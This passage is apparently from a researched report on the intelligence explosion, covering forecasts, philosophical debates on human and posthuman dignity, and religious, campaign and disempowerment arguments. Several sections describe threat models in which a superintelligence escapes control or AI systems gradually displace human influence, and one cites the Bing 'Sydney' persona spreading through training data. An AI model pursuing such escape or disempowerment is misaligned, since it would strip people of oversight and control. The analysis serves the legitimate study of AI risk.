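Where researchers work also seems to affect their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see newer systems, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. Either could explain the difference, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

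### The sceptical panel of 2009

Researchers were once much more dismissive. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, the computer scientist Bart Selman. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about both an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". The group that examined these ideas suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

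Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel, are also authors of Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper, which urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. This isn't a complete reversal, because the 2026 paper gives no probability and the 2009 report doesn't record whether or how individual members voted. Some panellists had also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate how likely it was, which is much of what the new paper tries to do. But the new paper's warning to heads of government is very different from the 2009 panel's recommendation to reassure the public.

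The change began well before today's language models. In 2009, Selman and Horvitz noted that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. About five years after the panel, Selman wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that sentiment had shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed the shift mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear well.

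The best later comparison is the 2023 AI Impacts survey of authors from AAAI's conference and five other venues. Slightly more than half of respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least roughly even odds of being correct. A panel of senior scientists and a large survey aren't directly comparable, but by 2023 researchers as a group no longer shared the panel's confidence.

### How forecasts have compared with results

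Recent forecasts of test results have tended to be too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth that both groups expected by the end of the year had already happened.

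The median expert also expected the same measure to reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. If the measure doubled every 131 days, METR's figure for the 50 percent horizon since 2023, it would reach eight hours in about six months. The experts may have expected the trend to slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for their median forecast to be right.

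Each AI Impacts survey since 2016 has also given an earlier date than the last for machines that can do every task, though the first change was only a year or two. Unbiased forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the original dates were too late. However, each survey has a different sample, which could explain part of the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reported at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. The agents in PostTrainBench were already doing the fine-tuning in early 2026, though not very well.

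Predictions about real work have a different record. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far shorter research tasks than implied by the METR trend or by AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an intelligence explosion in that year. OpenAI's own task horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either had projected. This is compatible with the results above because company research is messier than METR's tasks, so forecasters can underestimate test scores and still overestimate how useful the systems are.

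The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When its AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 for the intelligence explosion, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged, and other team members expected it later still. In December 2025 the *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the forecast for full automation of coding by about three to five years. A news report the following month gave 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence. The forecasts then moved earlier again, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. In November the whole team settled on 2027, with Eli Lifland, another author, moving his median from about 2030 to 2027 in that revision.

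Part of the instability comes from the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup and estimate how fast the result doubles, so a speedup of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This measures something closer to the feedback loop. But estimating the early speedup at 1.3 instead of 1.5 puts the forecast most of a doubling behind, and developers are poor judges of their own speed.

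The November revision relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, and outsiders can't see the study's strongest evidence. Other people also changed their views. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. The magazine calls that view an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, whom it describes as a small world. Those people were also reacting to the same report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

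In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks some forecasters have overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and complains that anyone who believed what the companies were already reporting should have changed their forecast months earlier. He also points out that a small difference in the rate of acceleration changes the forecast date a great deal. That makes a 2027 forecast and a confident 2050 forecast equally fragile. It also weakens the tentative extrapolation by Chan and colleagues that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

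### Claims that the singularity is here

Musk posted in January 2026 that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as quoted in an opinion piece in Fair Observer. His deadline for superhuman AI had just passed. The post doesn't specify an event that anyone could check, and Musk owns a company that gains from excitement about AI.

In July, Sam Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to the Australian magazine Insights. He argued that AI systems already amplify human intelligence and contribute to their own development, even if the change feels less dramatic than in science fiction. In this sense, the singularity begins as soon as a feedback loop exists, however weak it is. The records from Anthropic and OpenAI support this weaker claim, but not the stronger one that human affairs have become unpredictable or that machines have surpassed people. Altman,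 who heads a company that sells AI, expects the result to be "hugely positive", though he also warned that a few companies or governments could gain too much power over AI.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams, he was predicting that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people do in nearly every field, and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. He seems to have been responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof at that point. Later that month thezvi, in *AI #196*, treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such a proof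 would be a remarkable achievement, but mathematics has unusually clear standards of success, and a proof doesn't show that AI can run a research programme.

Wang's interests are harder to judge than Musk's, because he also warned that people could lose control of such systems. A warning can still help a company by advertising how powerful its products will be or giving it a say in the rules. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Wang's job gives him access to unreleased systems, which is a reason to take him seriously, but he offered no measurements that others could examine.

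The best-known sceptics also have something at stake. Yann LeCun, who is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he works on a different approach. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in Chan and colleagues' paper, though that alone doesn't show what he thinks of it. If he is right about language models, today's trends will level off before AI can do all the work of a researcher. But a software-driven explosion wouldn't require language models to reach human level at everything, only to become good enough at AI research to help find the approach that replaces them.

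Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. In one of AI 2027's endings, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030. Marcus could easily be right that this ending is fiction but wrong about how soon AI automates research. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 will have been wrong if, by the end of that year, no company has an AI system that it would choose over its entire research staff and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

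## The philosophical dispute over human and posthuman dignity

Whether a singularity would threaten human dignity depends less on its date than on what dignity is and who can have it. Philosophers argued about this long before today's language models, mostly in connection with drugs, genetic engineering and other human enhancements. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, counts Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and George Annas among the bioconservatives, who think enhancement would undermine dignity, and gives a transhumanist reply. Both sides mainly had altered humans in mind, so only some of their arguments apply to machines.

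Human dignity became politically important only recently. In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) reports that it appeared in about four constitutions between 1900 and 1945 and in more than 37 between 1945 and 1997. Many ancient writers thought of dignity as a personal excellence that few people possessed.

### The bioconservative case

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, the bioethicist Leon Kass supposes that enhancements are safe, available to everyone and freely chosen, and asks what could still be wrong with them. He starts from the philosopher Michael Sandel's view that people should appreciate life as a gift and not remake everything to suit their desires. Kass thinks this can't be the whole answer, because nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and cancer, and gratitude alone is no basis for deciding which to refuse. He adds a second sense of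 "given", something fixed from the start, as in a mathematical proof. In his view, humans have a given nature in this sense, and he suggests that turning a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, just as turning him into a cockroach would.

In Kass's argument, human nature deserves protection only if something in it is good. His candidates include natural procreation, the human life cycle, and longing and striving. He also cares how people improve themselves. People who keep facing what frightens them can understand how this makes them braver, whereas a drug that takes away fear doesn't produce courage. He also fears that millions of people choosing the same improvements would make society more uniform and leave less room for greatness, even if each choice is harmless by itself.

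Fukuyama, a political economist, is more concerned with equality. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, quotes him as saying that equal rights depend on a human essence that "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". Fukuyama calls this essence Factor X and objects that transhumanists want to modify it. A review of his book in The Christian Century lists the components of Factor X as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer agrees that rights need roots in human nature but finds the list thin, and asks about faith, hope and love. Bostrom takes Fukuyama to fear that infants, disabled people or unenhanced people in general could lose their equal standing if others were enhanced.

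In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that people who know that someone programmed their genes may feel less free to choose their own lives. He thinks this could undermine the "essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings". All parents shape their children, but a child can usually resist. First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* gives the example of a child who can always quit piano lessons and start working on cars, but can't get rid of genes that the parents chose to make the child musical.

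The legal scholar George Annas and his colleagues Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi fear violence between ordinary humans and a posthuman species. They expect posthumans to see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans to consider striking first. To prevent this, the three want the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity.

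### Bostrom's answer to two fears

Bostrom finds two fears behind these objections: that becoming posthuman would itself degrade people, and that posthumans would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom responds to the fear of degradation by pointing out that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and starvation, and that human nature includes a tendency to murder and torture. This is a weak reply to Kass, who had already conceded the point about disease. Bostrom has a better answer to Kass's prediction that mastery of human nature would inevitably make people contented and mediocre, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He objects that Huxley's characters aren't posthuman, because their rulers deliberately stunted their minds and conditioned them not to want independence. He proposes protecting people's freedom to decide for themselves.

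That would stop a tyrant, but free people could still produce the uniform society Kass fears by following fashion. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that nobody had the theory or data to predict such cultural effects. This undermines Kass's claim that the result is inevitable, but doesn't show he is wrong about the danger.

As for violence, Bostrom replies that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and have laws and institutions that stop one group from enslaving another. The tallest 90 percent of the population could in principle gang up and kill the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. He also expects enhanced people to differ by degrees and to overlap with unenhanced people, so no clear line would divide them into two warring species.

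This reply is much weaker for machines. Tall people have short relatives, friends and colleagues, and few see height as a cause to fight for. An AI system might have no such ties, and copies of one system could coordinate far more easily than tall people can. Bostrom treated separately the case of a being so capable that it, or a few like it, could take over the planet. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern "perhaps in a few decades", and that their makers would have to ensure they had humane inclinations. He wanted any programmer to have to make "a strong case" that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence "would be safer than the alternative".

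The test compares the risks of launching and not launching, so a programmer could pass it with a dangerous system if not launching looked more dangerous, for instance because a careless rival was about to launch. But it puts the burden of proof on the programmer, which makes it much stricter than Bostrom's rule for human enhancement. There, he wanted liberal states to interfere only when someone used enhancement to harm another person. At the time, he called superintelligence science fiction and wanted to keep it separate from the debate over enhancement.

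### Whether recognition can widen without loss

Bostrom argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses. They could be noble or excellent, perhaps more so than any human, and they could have the same inalienable claim to respect. He compares Fukuyama's view of moral recognition to an oval that can change shape but not area, so that including newcomers pushes others out. He doubts this view because Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people. He wants them to extend it to everyone who needs it, whether "flesh or silicon".

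These cases do show that one group can gain recognition without another losing it. But the people who gained it were humans who had always been the equals of those who excluded them, so the cases are weak evidence about beings that surpass all humans. Moreover, while humans could decide to recognise a superintelligence, how well it treated them would depend on whether it recognised them.

Bostrom adds that hunter-gatherers might already consider us posthuman, with our cities, telephones and long lives, yet we have kept our dignity. First Things answers that hunter-gatherers were fully human, and that taming fire was as impressive as reaching the moon. The objection is fair, because people have kept their moral status through enormous changes in their tools and knowledge, but that history doesn't show whether they would keep it if their minds changed as much.

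### Kolnai, Plastic World and Rubin's reply

Even if everyone kept equal moral status, people could lose dignity as a quality. Bostrom takes his account of this quality from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai (1900–1973), who found it in composure and restraint, in being beyond the reach of corrupting influences, and in a quiet power of self-assertion. On this account, a cat, an elephant or a landscape can also have dignity.

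Enhancement could raise or lower this kind of dignity. Better self-control would make people more composed, but a much greater capacity for compassion might make them less composed. The motive for enhancement also matters. Someone who takes a drug for clearer thinking because of a slick advertisement acts without much dignity, even if the drug later helps that person resist advertisements. Refusing the drug out of thoughtless prejudice would be just as undignified. Bostrom doesn't think present life sets a high standard of dignity, and asks how much there is in watching television for four or five hours a day.

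Superior machines could affect this kind of dignity without changing any humans. Humans like to think of themselves as the most intelligent species, and Bostrom admits that coming second "sounds like a demotion". He answers that rank and dignity differ, and that humans could take pride in belonging to a larger club that includes their successors. But he concedes that the best people in each field might lose whatever dignity comes from a distinguished position. People still admire human chess champions long after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, which suggests that such a loss is bearable, though it could be harder to bear in every field at once.

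Bostrom ends by imagining a "Plastic World" where superintelligent posthumans can reshape themselves and their surroundings almost at will. Most urgent moral problems, such as disease and poverty, would be easy to solve. That would leave more room for "quiet values", such as the dignity of a redwood forest. The inhabitants could have a "dignity of the strong" by choosing to respect these values and accept limits on their own power.

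In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Charles Rubin replies that Kolnai would have rejected Plastic World. Kolnai cared most that people can endure what they get, even if they never come to like it, and he saw the core of indignity as a refusal to live with the tension between how things are and how they should be. Beings who can change almost anything have little to endure. Rubin also sees no reason for them to restrain themselves. Human conquerors show mercy partly from religious duty and partly from prudence, because their luck may turn, and he doubts that quiet values would give posthumans a comparable reason. He expects dignity in such a world to become as rare as physical excellence in a mechanised society.

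Rubin misdescribes parts of the essay. He says Bostrom fails to confront Kolnai's warnings, such as the one about the French philosopher Condorcet's rational utopia, which would have no use for heroic virtue. But Bostrom quotes that passage and presents Plastic World as a way to think about the problem it raises. Rubin also claims that Bostrom expects posthumans to be "Bayesian rationalists", who have no convictions and only update probabilities. Bostrom used that figure in a discussion of modern culture, and said that such a person had arguably given up some autonomy. Rubin also says Bostrom never worries that the strong might refuse to restrain themselves, but Bostrom writes in a footnote that it is difficult to predict whether anyone would heed the quiet values.

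Rubin's main point still holds despite these mistakes. Kolnai wrote that the dignified "quietly defies the world", while Bostrom says dignity in Plastic World would not consist in defying it, so Bostrom has dropped part of the account he started from. He may be right that dignity takes another form among the powerful, but he can't rely on Kolnai for that. He can also reply that his posthumans would still face limits they hadn't chosen, because they would have to share resources and couldn't simply make others love or respect them. A single superintelligence without rivals might not face even those limits, so Rubin's doubt about self-restraint is more serious there than in the society Bostrom describes.

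In a chapter published by The New Atlantis (2009), Rubin notes that many transhumanists expect a singularity to put posthumans as far above us as we are above bacteria. If so, people alive today would be unlikely to recognise the posthuman world as good. Bostrom partly agrees. He imagines a seventeenth-century English aristocrat who visits the present, admires its medicine and wealth, and is appalled that the old order of rank and loyalty has gone. He thinks we would probably react similarly to society a few centuries from now. But if the gulf is that wide, neither critics nor enthusiasts can know whether the posthuman world would be better or worse than ours.

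### What equal status rests on

The prospect of a machine more intelligent than any human makes it urgent to work out what gives a being moral status, because the answer determines whether such a machine would have a higher moral status than humans.

| Basis of moral status | A newborn | A conscious machine that reasons like an adult | A conscious machine far superior to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
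| Degree of rational capacity | low status | same as an adult human | higher than humans |
| Membership of the human species | full status | none on this basis | none on this basis |
| Reaching a threshold of rational capacity | needs a further argument | full status | full status, equal to humans |

Immanuel Kant based dignity on the capacity for reason and moral agency, and denied that dignity comes in degrees. But people often place humans above animals because humans reason better, and by the same logic a mind that reasoned far better than humans would rank above humans. The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts degrees of moral status and gives more weight to the interests of beings with higher status, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. On this view, if a machine had ten times the status of a human, an hour of its pain would count as much as ten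 hours of equally intense human pain. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a "super-patient" and acknowledge that the possibility is controversial.

Basing dignity on species membership prevents this ranking. It also protects infants and people with severe mental disabilities, whom Kant's criterion seems to leave out. But its defenders have to explain why species should matter. Bostrom asked in 2004 whether we would deny moral status to a conscious, morally responsible visitor from outer space because she lacked a human essence. If "essence" instead means the capacity for moral agency, the visitor has it and enhanced people keep it. The components of Factor X raise the same problem, because a being of another kind could in principle have reason, language, moral choice and emotions.

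In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of carbon or silicon. They think rejecting this principle would be similar to racism, because a brain's material matters no more in itself than skin colour. They propose a matching principle for origins, so a designed mind would have the same status as an identical one that grew naturally.

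Someone could instead say that a being has full status if it belongs to a kind that normally has feelings or reason. This explains why a newborn counts, but a line of machines that normally reasoned would count too. Another defence compares humanity to a nation, which can favour its own members without claiming that they are worth more than outsiders. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar views to justify oppression. They add that a person's machine assistant may be more closely tied to that person's community than a stranger on the other side of the world. The defence also fails where people would need it most, because it gives machines an equally good reason to favour machines.

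On the threshold view, everyone who reaches a certain level of rational capacity has the same moral status, however far above that level they are. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has defended a view of this kind in his work on human enhancement. Contract law is similar. An adult must be competent to sign a contract, but a brilliant lawyer's signature is no more binding than any other competent adult's. If moral status has this structure, a superintelligence could reason far better than people without gaining any right to use them as tools.

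A sceptic can ask why the last threshold should lie just below the normal adult human level. Shulman and Bostrom are suspicious of a related claim, that human-sized minds happen to be the best at producing awareness or moral status. A superintelligence might have some ability as far beyond moral reasoning as moral reasoning is beyond feeling pain. Defenders can reply that beings who understand reasons and answer for their actions can make claims on one another, and that greater intelligence doesn't obviously add a higher kind of claim. This reply is a good reason to doubt that a higher rank exists, though nobody can rule out an ability that humans can't imagine.

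The threshold view still needs a further argument to protect infants, such as that they belong to a kind that normally reaches the threshold. With that argument, it is the most promising basis for equality, because it covers all humans and doesn't depend on a superior mind being loyal to our species.

### Stronger claims without higher status

Equal moral status doesn't guarantee an equal share of resources. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that someone who rejects degrees of moral status can still think it better to save a human than a bird, because the human has more at stake. A digital mind might have more at stake than a human. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries.

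Some of these involve energy use and speed. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. More speculatively, its pleasures could be as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much.

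Digital minds could also multiply very quickly, which would strain ordinary democratic principles. Suppose a government divides a fixed fund equally among a million people, and 99 million digital minds with the same moral status join them. Each payment falls to a hundredth of its former size, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to keep a human alive. If everyone has one vote, humans hold only 1 percent of the votes. Nobody has lost moral status in this example, so Bostrom could be right that recognition can widen without anyone losing it, but humans could still lose most of their income and political power. Shulman and Bostrom accept that widely held principles may already lead to serious trade-offs of this kind.

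*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper fails to distinguish a single mind whose interests outweigh a human's from a large number of minds whose interests do so collectively. The distinction matters for dignity. A thousand hungry people have a stronger claim to food than one hungry person, but nobody concludes that the one person is inferior. Copying digital minds therefore threatens the human share of resources but not the equality of individuals. A single mind whose interests always outweighed a human's would come much closer to having a higher rank, even if philosophers still called the two equal.

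Some restrictions on digital minds could be fair. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, states would probably limit births or make parents deposit enough money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds wouldn't discriminate against them.

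Shulman and Bostrom also consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, the human share would be worth a hundred times all of today's resources. They compare this protection of humans to society's support for the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think such an arrangement would be much easier to describe than to maintain. It would also protect human welfare better than human dignity, unless the more powerful minds regarded the human share as a right rather than a favour they could withdraw.

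### From enhanced people to machines

Claims on behalf of digital minds depend on machines being able to have moral status, and the comparison with enhanced people is weakest on this point. An enhanced person starts out as a conscious human, so there is little reason to doubt that they can suffer, but a machine might reason better than any human and feel nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether such a machine is possible and whether it would have any moral status. If it had none, people would owe it nothing for its own sake, but it could still be as dangerous as the posthumans Annas feared.

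Even if machines are conscious, familiar rules may not fit them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a court that sentences a digital mind to four years in prison. If the mind runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience four calendar years as 4,000 years. If the court instead counted four years of the mind's own experience, the sentence would be over in about a day and a half.

Kass's argument about human nature applies only partly to AI. Building a machine doesn't change anyone's nature, and the machine has no earlier nature for its makers to violate. His concern about effort and character does apply, because people who let machines make their decisions may never develop good judgement, just as a drug for fearlessness doesn't teach courage. But that could happen with ordinary AI systems, without a singularity.

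Habermas's worry is more serious for machines than for children. Bostrom replies to Habermas that a girl whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as one who got her genes by chance, and perhaps more if she is healthier and more capable. But she can still reject her parents' plans, whereas the makers of a digital mind might determine what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to design digital minds that reliably support human rights and privileges. They point out that programmers, unlike parents, have no natural default and must choose some preferences for the machine. They also think programmers might avoid the hidden inner conflicts that could make an engineered child unhappy.

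The makers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, but that doesn't justify giving it servile ones. A machine without inner conflict might suffer less, but its consent would mean less because its makers would have determined it in advance. Bostrom criticised Huxley's society for conditioning people not to want independence, so he needs to explain why designing willing servants is different. One possible answer is that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunted their subjects, while Shulman and Bostrom suggest a "light touch" preference that would leave a digital mind free to pursue its other interests. Shulman and Bostrom say they can't fully evaluate the objection.

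Makers who left out such a preference, out of respect for the machine's autonomy, would find it harder to show that launching it was safer than the alternative. If future AI systems have moral status, protecting human dignity may require controlling their desires to a degree that most people would find degrading if parents did it to a child.

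## How religious, campaign and industry documents describe what is at stake

Popes, campaigners and company leaders have written about these stakes for a much wider public than the philosophers did. They rarely say whether they mean dignity as moral status or as a quality, and many of the losses they describe could happen without a singularity.

### Dignity as a gift

The most prominent religious text is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, by Leo XIV (2026). LaPresse (2026) quotes his warning that human dignity "risks being overshadowed by new forms of dehumanisation", and his claim that no machine will ever replace the splendour of humanity. When he became pope, he had already cited the need to respond to AI and "another industrial revolution" as part of the reason for choosing his name. Leo XIII, an earlier pope, had written about workers' rights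 during the first industrial revolution.

"Overshadowed" is a weaker word than "destroyed". The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican document published two months before the encyclical, describes human dignity as infinite and as a free gift that nobody builds or acquires. This is the strongest form of dignity as moral status. On this view, a machine could outperform a person at everything without taking away any of their dignity. But technology can make people forget one another's dignity or act against it, and an unfair automated decision about someone's benefits could do that just as a superintelligence could.

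Leo's third chapter turns from the power of digital technology to the "underlying narratives" of transhumanism and posthumanism. The Vatican's International Theological Commission defines transhumanism as the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and even death, and calls this hope "both naive and arrogant". It says that posthumanism, in its strict sense, denies that there is a human form worth preserving and blurs the boundary between people and machines. The commission regards this as escapism that begins by devaluing humans. A posthumanist in this sense does not necessarily want to create the superhuman beings that Bostrom calls posthumans.

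The charge of naivety fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom, who defends transhumanism but has spent much of his career warning that technology could destroy humanity. The commission also overstates the contrast with its own faith, because Christianity promises that people will surpass their present condition too. In his third chapter, Leo links the authentic "more than human" to grace, and in its conclusion the commission describes sharing in God's life as true humanisation. Both sides agree that people long to exceed their natural limits, but they disagree about whether people should engineer the change themselves or receive it from God.

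Leo also puts human limits and human grandeur under the same heading. According to the commission, the two are connected because people's knowledge that they are finite makes them long for something beyond themselves. It thinks they go wrong if they treat their limits as all there is or flee into a "fictitious infinity". A reader who doesn't believe in God can accept part of this, since courage and loyalty would mean less to beings who could never lose anything. But that argument concerns dignity as a quality. It isn't a reason to leave a particular disease uncured, and the commission doesn't ask for that.

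The commission also worries that people will dream of remaking themselves while market forces damage the lives of those with few opportunities. This concern does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence, because expensive treatments and badly paid work already exist.

### What the Vatican means by intelligence

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier note from two of its departments, reports that some people hope for superintelligence, while others fear that it could one day "eclipse the human person". Its own argument is mainly about the word "intelligence". Researchers usually define machine intelligence by the tasks a system can do, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The note describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person and developing through a body, feelings, relationships and a search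 for truth. Its examples include a craftsman who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think.

Even if that is true, it has little bearing on whether a machine is dangerous, which depends on what the machine does, as Chalmers's answer to Searle implies. The Vatican's distinction can't show that a machine is safe, but it could stop people from inferring that a better performer is a more valuable being.

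The note also mixes permanent limits with temporary ones. It attributes "inherent limitations" to AI because AI works by logic and mathematics, but elsewhere it states that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. If human worth depended on temporary limits, every new model could reduce it. The Vatican's claim that reason is part of human nature, whether a person exercises it "well or poorly", is a firmer basis for human worth. It protects a newborn or a patient in a coma, and it resembles the further argument that the threshold view of moral status needs. It leaves open what people would owe a machine that turned out to be conscious.

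These texts also describe a religious loss. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) interprets *Antiqua et Nova* as teaching that the search for AI risks becoming idolatry. Mares (2026) reports a similar warning from the theological commission, that total trust in technology could replace the living God with a "virtual God". A similar secular risk is that people can stop using their own moral judgement once a machine always seems to know better. This can happen with today's chatbots, but a superintelligence would make it more tempting because its advice might usually be better than the person's own judgement.

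### Dignity in the *Statement on Superintelligence*

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It mentions dignity only in an accompanying paragraph, which lists possible harms: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and human extinction. The paragraph also acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

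The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the statement. The statement doesn't define dignity, which probably helped it attract people who would define the word differently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) put the number at more than 800 on the day of publication. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Such a broad list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence extends well beyond AI researchers, but not that the signatories fear the same thing or think superintelligence is near.

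Of the two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus would protect people from harm, and public support would protect their say in what happens to them. A signatory writing in Asia Times complains that superintelligence is a goal "determined by a privileged few". On this view, a few companies would wrong people by imposing superintelligence on them, even if it cured every disease.

The case for asking the public first is much stronger for superintelligence than it was for electricity or the internet, which nobody voted on. People could adopt those technologies gradually and regulate them after seeing what went wrong, but a superintelligence that escaped control might be impossible to correct. A ban would also impose a decision on people, including those who are ill and might have been cured, so public consent matters whichever choice a society makes.

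The statement assumes that superintelligence is possible and that the companies' aim of building it in the coming decade should be taken seriously. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence reached through twenty years of steady engineering would raise the same questions of control and consent, though the public would have more time to answer them.

### Losing influence without a sudden event

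*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a jump in AI capability or a machine plotting to seize power. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wishes fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been able to do without human work and thought.

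In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would dry up unless governments redistributed income, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Four pressures push in this direction:

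- A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.
- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training.
- Employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for machines.
- People stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, so human skills decline before the machines are fully ready.

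Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a few years of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about states, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly. Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The spread of harmful cultural ideas has been limited because a community ruined by them could no longer pass them on, but ideas that AI systems pass to one another would not have that limit. As an early and fairly harmless example, they describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted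 their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now reproduce the character with little prompting.

The three systems could also weaken one another's defences. A government might try to protect human wages, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of their profits to change government policy and public opinion.

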